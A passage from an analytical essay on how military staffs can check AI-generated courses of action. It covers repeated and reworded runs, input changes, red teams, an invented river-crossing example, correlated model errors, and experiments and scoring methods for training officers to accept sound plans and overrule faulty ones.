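When the plans arrive, one officer saves the prompt, the attached documents, the settings and the tool's name and version. Instructions from an Army staff exercise, published by DVIDS, are a useful starting list. They require the model to prompt the user for the level of command, the unit, the name of the operation, any existing order and the commander's main intelligence questions before it drafts anything.

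The officer also needs to check what data the tool never received. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) looked at how AI might help with ammunition resupply and air mission planning. Much of the data these tools would need was held only by individual units, often in slides or in spreadsheets that each unit had laid out its own way. A tool can't include a company in its plan if the only record of that company is in a spreadsheet the tool never received.

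The record should also include failed attempts. Another War on the Rocks article suggests that some users of a language-model tool got better answers because they persisted with it. But if a staff saves only the last of twelve prompts, nobody can tell later whether the staff improved the plan or kept asking until it got the plan it wanted.

The staff then applies the five tests, doing the arithmetic on paper, and identifies the assumptions that must hold for each plan to work. For each assumption, it notes the source, its date and what would happen if the assumption were false. In step 7, the staff changes the doubtful assumptions that would have serious consequences if false.

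### Repeating the run

A model might rank a different option first if it is asked again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each question five times. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

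Consistent answers alone are not evidence that a plan is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on these questions, giving the same answer all five times for 72 per cent of prompts. It also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Written plans can vary in more ways than multiple-choice answers. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models, all now old, to recommend responses to a crisis between the United States and China. Some pairs of answers to the same prompt had almost nothing in common. For most of the models, even with the temperature set to zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than rerunning it did. A staff should therefore reword the request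 in a few of its runs.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026) describe the closest published match to this step in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. They ask a model to choose between two options ten times, then swap the order of the options or ask which is worse instead of which is better. Finally, they try narrower and wider versions of the question. If the answer changes in the repeats or the rewordings, they treat the recommendation as having no support yet. Out of 100 everyday choices, this was true of 25 recommendations from GPT-5.6 Sol and 81 from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

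The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they would give the same answer twice. One question was whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models said they were 100 per cent confident and then changed their answers when asked again.

Vardi and Sedoc also used 30 questions for which experts had named the better option. Whenever a model's answer stayed the same across repeats and rewordings, it matched the experts' choice. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, which they call being "stubborn". A split result isn't necessarily a fault. If two crossings are about equally good, the tool may well alternate between them, and the commander can choose on other grounds.

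Within each model family, more capable models did better on these tests, but *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarizes research finding that larger models are not necessarily steadier. A staff should therefore repeat the count after every update.

Ten runs are enough to show a strong preference. Each should start in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence it. The staff groups the resulting plans by their main feature, such as where the tanks cross, because the wording will differ every time. If the tool is ranking existing plans, the staff should also shuffle their order for each run. In one part of the nuclear study with two options per question, Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever option came second 65 per cent of the time.

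### Changing inputs and weights

Changing an input shows what the ranking depends on and whether the tool used that input. In a staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, trainers put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind schedule. The AI tool responded with two new intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units, which a good intelligence officer might also have asked. If the output had not changed, the staff would have had reason to suspect the sort of bug Vidra and colleagues found, where software saved a setting and then ignored it.

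The staff changes one input at a time, since otherwise it can't tell which change mattered. If two inputs can replace each other, as two bridges might, it should also try removing both. The relevant specialist chooses the new value, which should be the worst plausible one, because the staff learns nothing useful if the tool drops a plan after someone sets its convoys' speed to zero.

Next the staff replaces the tool's weights with those it wrote down in step 1. The staff does this before the wargame because it may have time to wargame only one or two plans, and it should know which ones could rank first. If the tool has no visible weights, the staff can score the plans itself.

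### The opposing team, the comparison and the record

An opposing team, often called a red team, looks for ways to make the plan fail. The Army War College's *Maximize Your Returns* recommends making such teams, made up of officers, sergeants and civilian experts, available to any organisation. Red teams have become less common. Writing in War on the Rocks, a former member of US Central Command's red team says this is because planners are short of time and people and dislike being challenged, and because commanders struggled with uncomfortable analysis even when they could see it was valid.

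AI tools make some of this easier because officers have less pride at stake in a plan that software wrote. The tools also save time that a headquarters could spend on the opposing team. Two officers and half an hour are enough for a small plan, provided neither officer wrote the prompt.

The staff compares the tool's plan with its own sketch and asks about each difference. The tool may have found something better, or it may have lacked a fact that everybody in the room knew. The staff can also run a second tool. US Space Command did something similar in November 2025, when it brought together more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order (U.S. Space Command, *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit*, 2025). *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that four teams used three AI tools between them, and that each team changed tools on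 the second day. Staff members checked the output, an approach one organiser called "AI generated, human curated".

Changing tools is a good habit to copy, but we can't tell from the summit which tool planned better or whether the checking worked. The teams also tried different ways of prompting, and on the second day they already knew the problem. For a fair comparison, a staff should give both tools the same inputs and prompt, and have someone who hasn't seen the first result read the second.

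In the last step, the staff records in a few lines whether the commander accepted, changed or rejected the plan, the main reason for the decision, and what would have changed it. Perry compares this kind of log to an aircraft's flight recorder. After 50 missions, a headquarters could use the log to see which of its reasons for overruling the tool had been good.

### A river crossing with three bridges

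In this invented case, a brigade has to cross a river tonight and hold a road junction on the far side before an enemy reserve arrives at 0800. The brigade has 300 vehicles, including 60 tanks of 66 tonnes each. The commander wants the junction quickly but needs a brigade that can fight again tomorrow. The staff therefore gives speed a weight of 0.5, low losses 0.3 and ease of supply 0.2.

The staff first sketches a plan by hand for a crossing at the southern bridge, with the brigade's bridging company laying a floating bridge beside it. Then it runs the tool, which ranks a crossing at the northern bridge first, the southern second and the central third.

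All three plans start at 0200 and pass the five tests. At 100 vehicles an hour, the brigade needs three hours to cross the northern bridge. It then drives 20 kilometres to the junction at 20 kilometres an hour, so the last vehicle arrives at 0600. The southern crossing also takes three hours, but the drive is 40 kilometres, so the last vehicle arrives at 0700. The central bridge carries only 75 vehicles an hour, and the last vehicle arrives at 0730 after a 30-kilometre drive.

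The northern plan assumes that the bridge can carry the tanks. The tool's data list the bridge's load limit as 70 tonnes, from a survey in March. The river flooded in April, and the engineer officer thinks the limit could now be as low as 50 tonnes. The staff repeats the original run until it has ten results, then does ten runs for each of three changes.

| Change to the inputs | Northern crossing first | Central crossing first | Southern crossing first |
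| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Enemy reserve arrives at 0700 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Convoys average 15 km/h | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Northern bridge carries 50 tonnes | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The northern crossing won six times out of ten, which makes it a favourite at most. Its long-run win rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent, based on a 95 per cent Wilson interval.

The earlier enemy arrival and the slower convoys change the counts by no more than two, which could easily be chance. Lowering the load limit has a much larger effect. The northern plan then never comes first and ranks third in eight of the ten runs. If the limit made no difference, the chance of all six northern wins falling in the same set of ten would be about 1 per cent. The result also makes tactical sense, because the tanks would have to use another bridge and the enemy could fight them and the infantry separately.

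On ten-point scales, the northern plan scores 9 for speed, 5 for low losses and 6 for supply, while the southern plan scores 7 on all three. The northern plan leads by 7.6 to 7.0 with the tool's weights, which are 0.6 for speed and 0.2 for each of the others. It also leads with the commander's weights, by 7.2 to 7.0, so the choice between the two sets of weights does not change the ranking. Both comparisons assume that the bridge can carry the tanks.

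Two officers then play the enemy. Their best move is to destroy whichever bridge the brigade is using at 0330, when a northern or southern crossing would have 150 vehicles on each bank. The floating bridge in the hand-made sketch would let the rest of the brigade keep crossing. The input record shows that the tool never proposed one because nobody had put the bridging company on the list of units.

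The staff adds the floating bridge to the southern plan and briefs the commander:

> We recommend the southern crossing, which gets us to the junction at 0700, an hour before the enemy. The tool ranked the northern bridge first in six runs out of ten, and that route is an hour faster. But the northern plan relies on a bridge load limit from before the April flood. If the real limit is 50 tonnes, our tanks can't use the bridge and the plan drops to third. Engineers can inspect the bridge by 2200. If it will take the tanks, you could still go north and arrive an hour earlier, but we'd expect heavier losses. We've added a floating bridge in the south in case the enemy destroys the main one. The tool's runs didn't include it because we left the bridging company off the tool's list, and we haven't rerun the tool since. We need your approval for the inspection now and your choice of crossing at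 2200.

The briefing gives the commander a fact to check and a time to decide. The staff doesn't know why the model preferred the northern bridge, so the briefing doesn't offer a reason. "The system scores the northern crossing at 7.6" would have been shorter, but it would have left out the old survey.

### The ten-minute version

Perry argues that stopping to question a model's reasoning in the middle of a fight could be fatal. He would test the model thoroughly beforehand and study its logs afterwards. That is reasonable for an incoming missile, but an order to cross a river can usually wait ten minutes. If each run takes less than a minute and several can go at once, a staff could do the following:

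1. Before anyone looks at the ranking, the senior planner names a preferred option and gives one reason (one minute).
2. Someone saves the prompt and starts four more runs, to make five in all (one minute).
3. Meanwhile, the staff picks the fact that the top plan most depends on, and finds its source and date (three minutes).
4. It changes that fact to the worst plausible value and does five more runs (two minutes).
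5. An officer who didn't write the prompt makes the enemy's best move against the plan (two minutes).
6. The staff tells the commander the counts, the doubtful fact and the enemy's move, and writes one line in the log (one minute).

This version omits the written weights, the second tool, the hand-made sketch and most of the assumptions. In place of the five tests, officers rely on whatever they notice as they read. The counts are also less reliable. An option that comes first in 60 per cent of runs over the long term will come first in at least three of five runs only 68 per cent of the time.

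The biggest loss is that the staff tests only one fact. In the river case, a staff that tested the load limit would probably catch the problem. If it tested the enemy's arrival time instead, the northern crossing would look even stronger, and the staff could send 60 tanks to a bridge that might not hold them. Either way, it would probably not notice the missing bridging company. The short version therefore suits decisions that the commander can reverse, or plans very similar to one the staff has already checked in full.

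### What the procedure cannot catch

A second tool is little help with errors that both tools make, and language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two of the best tools may therefore be less independent than a headquarters expects.

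Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

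Suppose two planning tools each get one mission in ten wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one mission out of 100. If half of the first tool's errors also occur in the second, both would be wrong in five. A disagreement between the tools is still worth investigating, but agreement should add only a little to a staff's confidence. A logistics officer who has seen neither plan would probably give a better second opinion on fuel needs than the second tool.

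False inputs are harder to deal with when the staff believes them too. If the enemy has planted a report that the southern bridge is intact, the tool will use it in every run, the hand-made COA will also rely on it, and the opposing team may too. In Wong's story, fake posts and news reports distort the tool's estimate of enemy losses until the intelligence officer checks it against satellite images and human sources. Likewise, somebody has to go and look at the bridge, or find a source that the enemy couldn't have influenced.

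The procedure also can't assess an option that nobody thought of, and the hand-made sketch adds only one option. A staff can ask the tool for something that isn't on its list, but may get a variation on the options already there. Jensen and colleagues tried this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and asking for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 40 of 136 answers, but their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

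Giving people different starting points may work better. At the Space Command summit, each of the four teams planned from a different viewpoint, such as working with allies or having the rest of the armed forces support the command. The team that planned around support from the rest of the armed forces produced the most options, though the number doesn't show whether any were good. A brigade could do the same on a small scale by having one pair of officers plan the crossing without using any of the three bridges.

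## Training officers to accept sound plans and overrule faulty ones

After working through the whole procedure, a staff still has to act on what it found, and it can go wrong in two ways. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

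Training should produce calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice as often as its accuracy warrants and overruling it in the right cases. An officer can accept the right proportion of plans and still accept every faulty one. If a tool writes 100 plans, ten of them faulty, and an officer rejects ten sound plans and accepts the rest, the acceptance rate of 90 per cent matches the tool's accuracy, but the accepted plans include all ten faulty ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a definition based on telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

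### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how future officers treat machine advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after the cadet answered, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

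The main results come from the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer.

| Result | Rounds it is a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed a wrong AI answer, modelled rate | Only those in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
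| "Algorithm aversion" | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row includes rounds in which nobody could make this mistake because the AI was right. The second row is more useful to an instructor who wants to know how often a wrong recommendation misleads a cadet, which is about one time in 12. On either measure, the cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

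The 44 per cent in the third row most likely includes everyone who didn't switch answers, many of whom had already answered correctly and had nothing to reject. The figure represents 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the AI was right in about 258 of the 516. If all 229 were rejections of good advice, the cadets would have rejected almost nine out of ten correct answers, which is unlikely given that they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so the 44 per cent doesn't reliably show how often cadets refuse good advice.

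West Point's teaching may not explain the cadets' lower error rate. The cadets knew more about AI, but a person's measured AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Training was not assigned at random, and West Point chooses its students. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT became popular in between. Part of the difference may come from a general tendency to keep one's first answer, because the cadets changed their minds less often whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

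Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues see the increased switching as a sign of good judgement, which it often would be outside the laboratory, but not in this experiment.

The task also differs a lot from reviewing a COA. The cadet can see an aircraft that is either friendly or enemy, whereas a COA may be sound in nine respects and fail in a tenth, which may depend on a report the officer has never read. The study is decent evidence that future officers do not automatically obey a machine, but it doesn't show which lesson a school should teach.

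### Limited knowledge and self-confidence

The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). It measured how often people changed their answer after getting input from the AI. Those with the least AI background switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

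If that is right, a short awareness course, like the one the Marine Corps ordered for everyone, could move some people from the cautious end of the curve to its peak. But the experiment compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course, and a switch could be to either a right or a wrong answer. Only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve is also based on few people. The later study with cadets found no effect of background, so a school should test its own students before it redesigns an introductory course around this curve.

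Skill at the task itself had the more intuitive effect of making people less likely to switch to the AI's answer. Those who got none of the five practice rounds right switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. This fits the argument for teaching officers to plan by hand first, though skill could also make them slower to accept a useful correction.

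### What senior officers say they would trust

More experienced officers may start from a different position. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust when several change at once.

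Officers' average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust the most, and it fell to 0.47 when deaths were at their highest level. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

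These preferences are sensible, but they concern imaginary systems. An officer who demands 95 per cent accuracy in a survey may still approve a bad plan at three in the morning. The sample was also unrepresentative and small, with nearly 100 usable responses according to Lushenko's account for the Modern War Institute. He also describes a follow-up survey of almost 500 university students training as officers. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. A lieutenants' course and a war college may therefore need to correct opposite tendencies, although stated trust alone can't establish that.

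### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

Experiments with Israeli forces come closer to real staff work. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanatory features to the display reduced this aversion. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reproduces the abstract.

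Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

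The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But officers can prefer human advice without rejecting correct advice from an AI. Suppose they approve 60 strikes out of 100 on human advice and 50 on the AI's. If the ten extra approvals were mistakes, the officers were right to be more careful with the AI, and a transparent display that raised approvals on its advice to 60 would make their decisions worse. The earlier experiments on explanations give some reason to worry about this, since explanations can make people accept right and wrong answers alike.

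The participants also knew that researchers were studying them. To learn how its graduates will behave when they are tired and have a queue of recommendations, a school has to test them in similar conditions.

### What training has changed so far

In a much-cited review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Later research suggests that training can reduce the bias, though nobody has shown that a course can eliminate it.

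*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect considerably, but wrong advice still misled experienced readers who could have done the job well without it.

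Warnings are the simplest form of training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students classify images of tissue in an invented medical task. Students followed wrong advice less often when told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time than when told that it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the last experiment, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

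In that task, the AI's mistakes all went in one direction, and people could learn the pattern and repeat it after they stopped using the AI. The warning also reduced this effect. An instructor who gives a class faulty plans should therefore correct every fault before students leave, because some students could otherwise learn the errors.

Letting trainees experience a tool's failures seems more promising than warning them about failures, but the benefits can be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them worked through cases where the alarm failed to go off, while the others were only told that this might happen. Those who had experienced the failures later relied less blindly on the alarms and missed fewer problems, but they were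 no better at resisting a wrong diagnosis. Practice at noticing what a tool left out may therefore do little to help planners reject a bad recommendation, so a course needs exercises for both.

Bad experiences can also make people reject too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people watched an AI tool draw diagrams and then decided how much they would pay to use it. The more errors they had seen, the less they offered. Offering less is reasonable when the errors reflect the tool's quality, but an instructor who plants faults makes the tool look worse than it is.

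A lesson may improve people's understanding of their own ability without changing their decisions. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. A tutorial on logical reasoning helped people judge their own performance more accurately but did not improve that performance when the AI misled them. In a task about art, people who held up well against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, so a test made up only of faulty plans would overrate people like them.

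### An exercise with 40 plans

A fair exercise therefore has to mix sound and faulty plans and count both the faulty plans officers accept and the sound ones they overrule. In the design below, a small team reviews 40 machine-generated COAs, ten of which contain a planted error. At six minutes per plan, the review takes four hours, which leaves two of the six hours that the sample timetable gives to the exercise in month 7.

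1. Instructors prepare 40 short plans for similar missions, each with a map, the main figures and the reports that the tool used.
2. They make a faulty twin for 20 of them by changing one thing, such as the date of a bridge survey or the type of camera on an aircraft.
3. Half the teams get the faulty twins of plans 1 to 10, and the other half get those of plans 11 to 20. Every team therefore sees ten faulty plans and 30 sound ones.
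4. Specialists who did not write the plans check all the versions. If they can't agree that a planted error would make the plan fail, the instructors replace it.
5. Each team reviews its plans in random order, accepts or rejects each one and writes down the main reason in a sentence.
6. In the review session, the instructors reveal every planted error and go through some of the sound plans that teams rejected.

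Testing both sound and faulty versions of a plan matters because teams can find a plan suspicious for reasons unrelated to its error. If 40 per cent of teams reject the sound version and 45 per cent reject the faulty one, hardly anyone noticed the fault. Teams' written reasons also help show whether they found it. A team that rejects the faulty plan because it dislikes the route has made the right decision without noticing that the camera can't see through cloud.

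The ten errors should differ and require different specialists to find them. A fault shared by most of a tool's options, as in DASH-2, should have its own exercise, because a team that finds it in one option will also find it in the others.

Writing 40 plans by hand would take a small faculty a long time. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes software that could help. The researchers worked with scenario writers at the US Army's staff college and used AI agents to predict where units would be at each stage of a fictional operation and to draft part of the order. Their design requires a person to check the positions. Human checking is essential here too, because a language model may introduce faults into the 30 supposedly sound plans, and the school would then mark down the team that found them.

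Instructors can test how the tool's recommendation affects a team by adding a few pairs of plans. The team chooses one plan from each pair, sees which one the tool ranks first, and then chooses again. Liu recommends comparing decisions before and after the advice in cases where the advice is wrong. If a team chose correctly in eight such cases before seeing the ranking but in only five afterwards, the ranking led to three more wrong choices. If the team got only five right before seeing the ranking, its problem is planning skill.

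### Scoring two teams

Suppose two teams finish the exercise with the invented results below. The last column shows a team that accepts every plan without reading it.

| | Team A | Team B | Accepts everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty plans rejected (of 10) | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 30) | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 40) | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| Share of rejected plans that were faulty | 54% | 30% | – |

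An instructor who counted only the planted errors each team caught would rank Team B first, but Team B rejected 30 of the 40 plans. A team that rejected 30 plans at random would catch an average of 7.5 of the ten faults, and would catch at least nine about one time in five. Team A rejected only 13 plans. A team that rejected 13 at random would catch at least seven faults less than one time in 100.

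The number of correct decisions is also a poor score. Most of the plans are sound, so a team that accepted every one would get 30 out of 40 right, only one fewer than Team A got through careful work.

A better measure is d′ ("d prime"), from signal-detection theory. The theory assumes that each plan arouses some amount of suspicion in the team, and that faulty plans arouse more on average, though some sound plans arouse more than some faulty ones. The team rejects every plan that arouses more suspicion than a set threshold. d′ is the difference between the average suspicion for faulty plans and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the team can't tell faulty plans from sound ones.

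To calculate it, an instructor converts each rejection rate into a z-score, which any spreadsheet can do with its normal-distribution function, and subtracts:

- Team A rejected 70 per cent of faulty plans (z = 0.52) and 20 per cent of sound ones (z = −0.84), so its d′ is 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.4.
- Team B rejected 90 per cent of faulty plans (z = 1.28) and 70 per cent of sound ones (z = 0.52), so its d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.8.

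The measure separates how well a team tells sound plans from faulty ones from how readily it rejects plans. If Team B rejected only 20 per cent of sound plans, as Team A does, its d′ implies that it would catch about 47 per cent of the faulty ones. If Team A rejected plans as readily as Team B, it would catch about 97 per cent. Team B's higher catch rate therefore comes from rejecting plans more readily.

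*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that shows why this separation is useful. People followed correct AI advice 67.8 per cent of the time with one interface and 77.4 per cent with another, but they also followed wrong advice more often with the second interface, with the rate rising from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent. The d′ calculated from these rates is about 0.3 for the first interface and 0.4 for the second, so the change mainly made people follow the AI more.

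Team B's suspicion is sometimes justified. It missed one faulty plan where Team A missed three, but it rejected 15 more sound plans than Team A did. Team B's results are better if missing a faulty plan does more than seven and a half times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That could be true of strikes near a hospital but is unlikely for routine supply convoys. Even where it is true, it would be better to have Team A and ask it to be more suspicious.

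One exercise is not enough to show that Team A is better at spotting faults. With only ten faulty plans, each team's d′ could easily be off by about one in either direction, so the gap between 1.4 and 0.8 may be chance. The difference in how many sound plans they rejected, six against 21, is much too large to be chance, so the school can fairly tell Team B that it rejects too readily. If a team catches all ten faulty plans or rejects no sound ones, d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy is to add half a plan to each count of rejections and one to each total.

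### How many judgements a fair test needs

A school that introduces this training will want to know whether it works. It could randomly give half the teams a day of practice with faulty plans and the other half a day of ordinary planning, then test everyone on new plans. Suppose the ordinary teams catch 70 per cent of planted errors and the school hopes that the practice raises this to 85 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of judgements each half needs:

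n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there. The 0.84 gives the school an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Only judgements of faulty plans count towards the 118, because sound plans contain no errors to catch.

The formula requires independent judgements, but ten decisions by one team are not independent. A team with a good logistics officer, for example, will do well on all the supply faults. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgements per team and r measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With ten faulty plans per team, each half would need 12 teams if r were 0. If r is 0.1, the 118 judgements become about 224, and each half needs 23 teams. If r is 0.2, each half needs 34.

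The US Army's staff college could probably run this test, with about 30 groups in each half. A smaller school could pool results over several years or with another college, as long as both use the same plans and keep the answers secret.

The school also has to check that the practice hasn't just produced more teams like Team B. To detect a rise in the rejection of sound plans from 20 to 30 per cent, it would need about 290 independent judgements of sound plans in each half. If officers rejected more sound plans as well as more faulty ones, the course would have taught them suspicion, and the school would miss this if it measured only how many faulty plans they caught.

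### Frequent faults in class and rare ones in service

A quarter of the plans in the exercise are faulty, which makes scoring easier, but a real tool with that failure rate would be very poor. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do better without automation once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. Students who freely reject plans in this exercise are responding sensibly to what they see. Instructors should tell them beforehand that the school chose the number of faults and that this number does not indicate how often the real tool fails.

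The share of a team's objections that are right could fall sharply after graduation. Suppose Team A joins a headquarters whose tool writes sound plans 97 per cent of the time, and the team still rejects faulty and sound plans at the same rates as in class. Out of 1,000 plans, 30 are faulty. The team rejects 21 of those and 194 sound ones, so only about one in ten of its objections is right, compared with more than half in class, and both the commander and the team will notice the drop.

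Officers will probably start objecting less where their suspicions are usually wrong, even if they have forgotten nothing they learned in school. If they cut their rejections of sound plans to 2 per cent while remaining equally good at telling sound plans from faulty ones, they will catch only about a quarter of the faulty ones.

Research on other kinds of automation suggests the same. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people watch highly reliable systems less carefully and detect more failures when a system fails more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a chess study that Liu reanalysed, a sudden drop in the quality of the AI's advice made people's performance fall sharply, and it only partly recovered. A staff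 could face the same problem if a software update made its AI's advice worse.

A course can add a second stage, in which instructors put a single faulty plan into an ordinary exercise weeks after students have practised on the 40 plans, when everyone is busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people watch automation less closely when they have several tasks at once, so the other work should be real and urgent. Instructors should tell students at the start of the year that this may happen. They must also mark the file in a way only they can see and make sure no copy reaches a live planning system.

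A group's result on one hidden fault is weak evidence of its ability, so the school should score the class as a whole. If 42 of 60 groups catch their fault, the true detection rate is probably between 57 and 80 per cent. The groups that missed it can look at what they skipped. If a group did not check the source and date of its most important fact because the tool had been right all month, the remedy is to do that check on every plan, including those nobody suspects.

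## Setting what the commander must decide and answer for

A team that catches most faults in class can't use that skill in a headquarters that gives it 30 seconds per plan and no right to refuse. Armies promise that a human will stay in charge, but a signature on the order doesn't prove this, because the person who signed may have had no real chance to judge the plan.

### Five conditions for a real decision

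To judge a machine-generated COA, a commander needs the authority to refuse it, enough time, the right information, the competence to use that information, and an alternative plan. An inspector who visits a month later can check all five by reading the headquarters' records and asking a few questions.

| Condition | What the inspector checks | Sign that it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to refuse | The standing order that names who may reject a plan, and the log of rejections | Rejecting a plan takes more signatures than accepting one |
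| Time | Minutes from the plans' arrival to the decision, divided by the number of plans | Ten plans arrive at 0312 and the commander approves one at 0316 |
| Information | Whether the staff can find the source and date of a figure that the inspector picks | The staff has only the tool's own rationale |
| Competence | Recent results on a mix of sound and faulty plans, using the current version of the tool | The only record is a certificate of attendance |
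| A real alternative | What the unit would have done after a refusal, and whether it still had the fuel and time | The convoys had already left on the recommended route |

The log can reveal a problem even if every entry looks proper. Suppose a staff has reviewed 200 plans and rejected none. If 3 per cent of the tool's plans are faulty and the staff catches 70 per cent of those, the staff should have rejected about four. The chance of it rejecting none is about 1.4 per cent, so either the tool is much better than its test record or the staff has stopped judging the plans.

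Having an alternative is the easiest condition to lose by accident. In the river-crossing example, the commander could wait until 2200 because both the northern and southern crossings were still possible. If the staff had sent the fuel trucks north at 2000 to save time, refusing the northern plan might have meant not crossing that night.

### Fifty minutes to check ten plans

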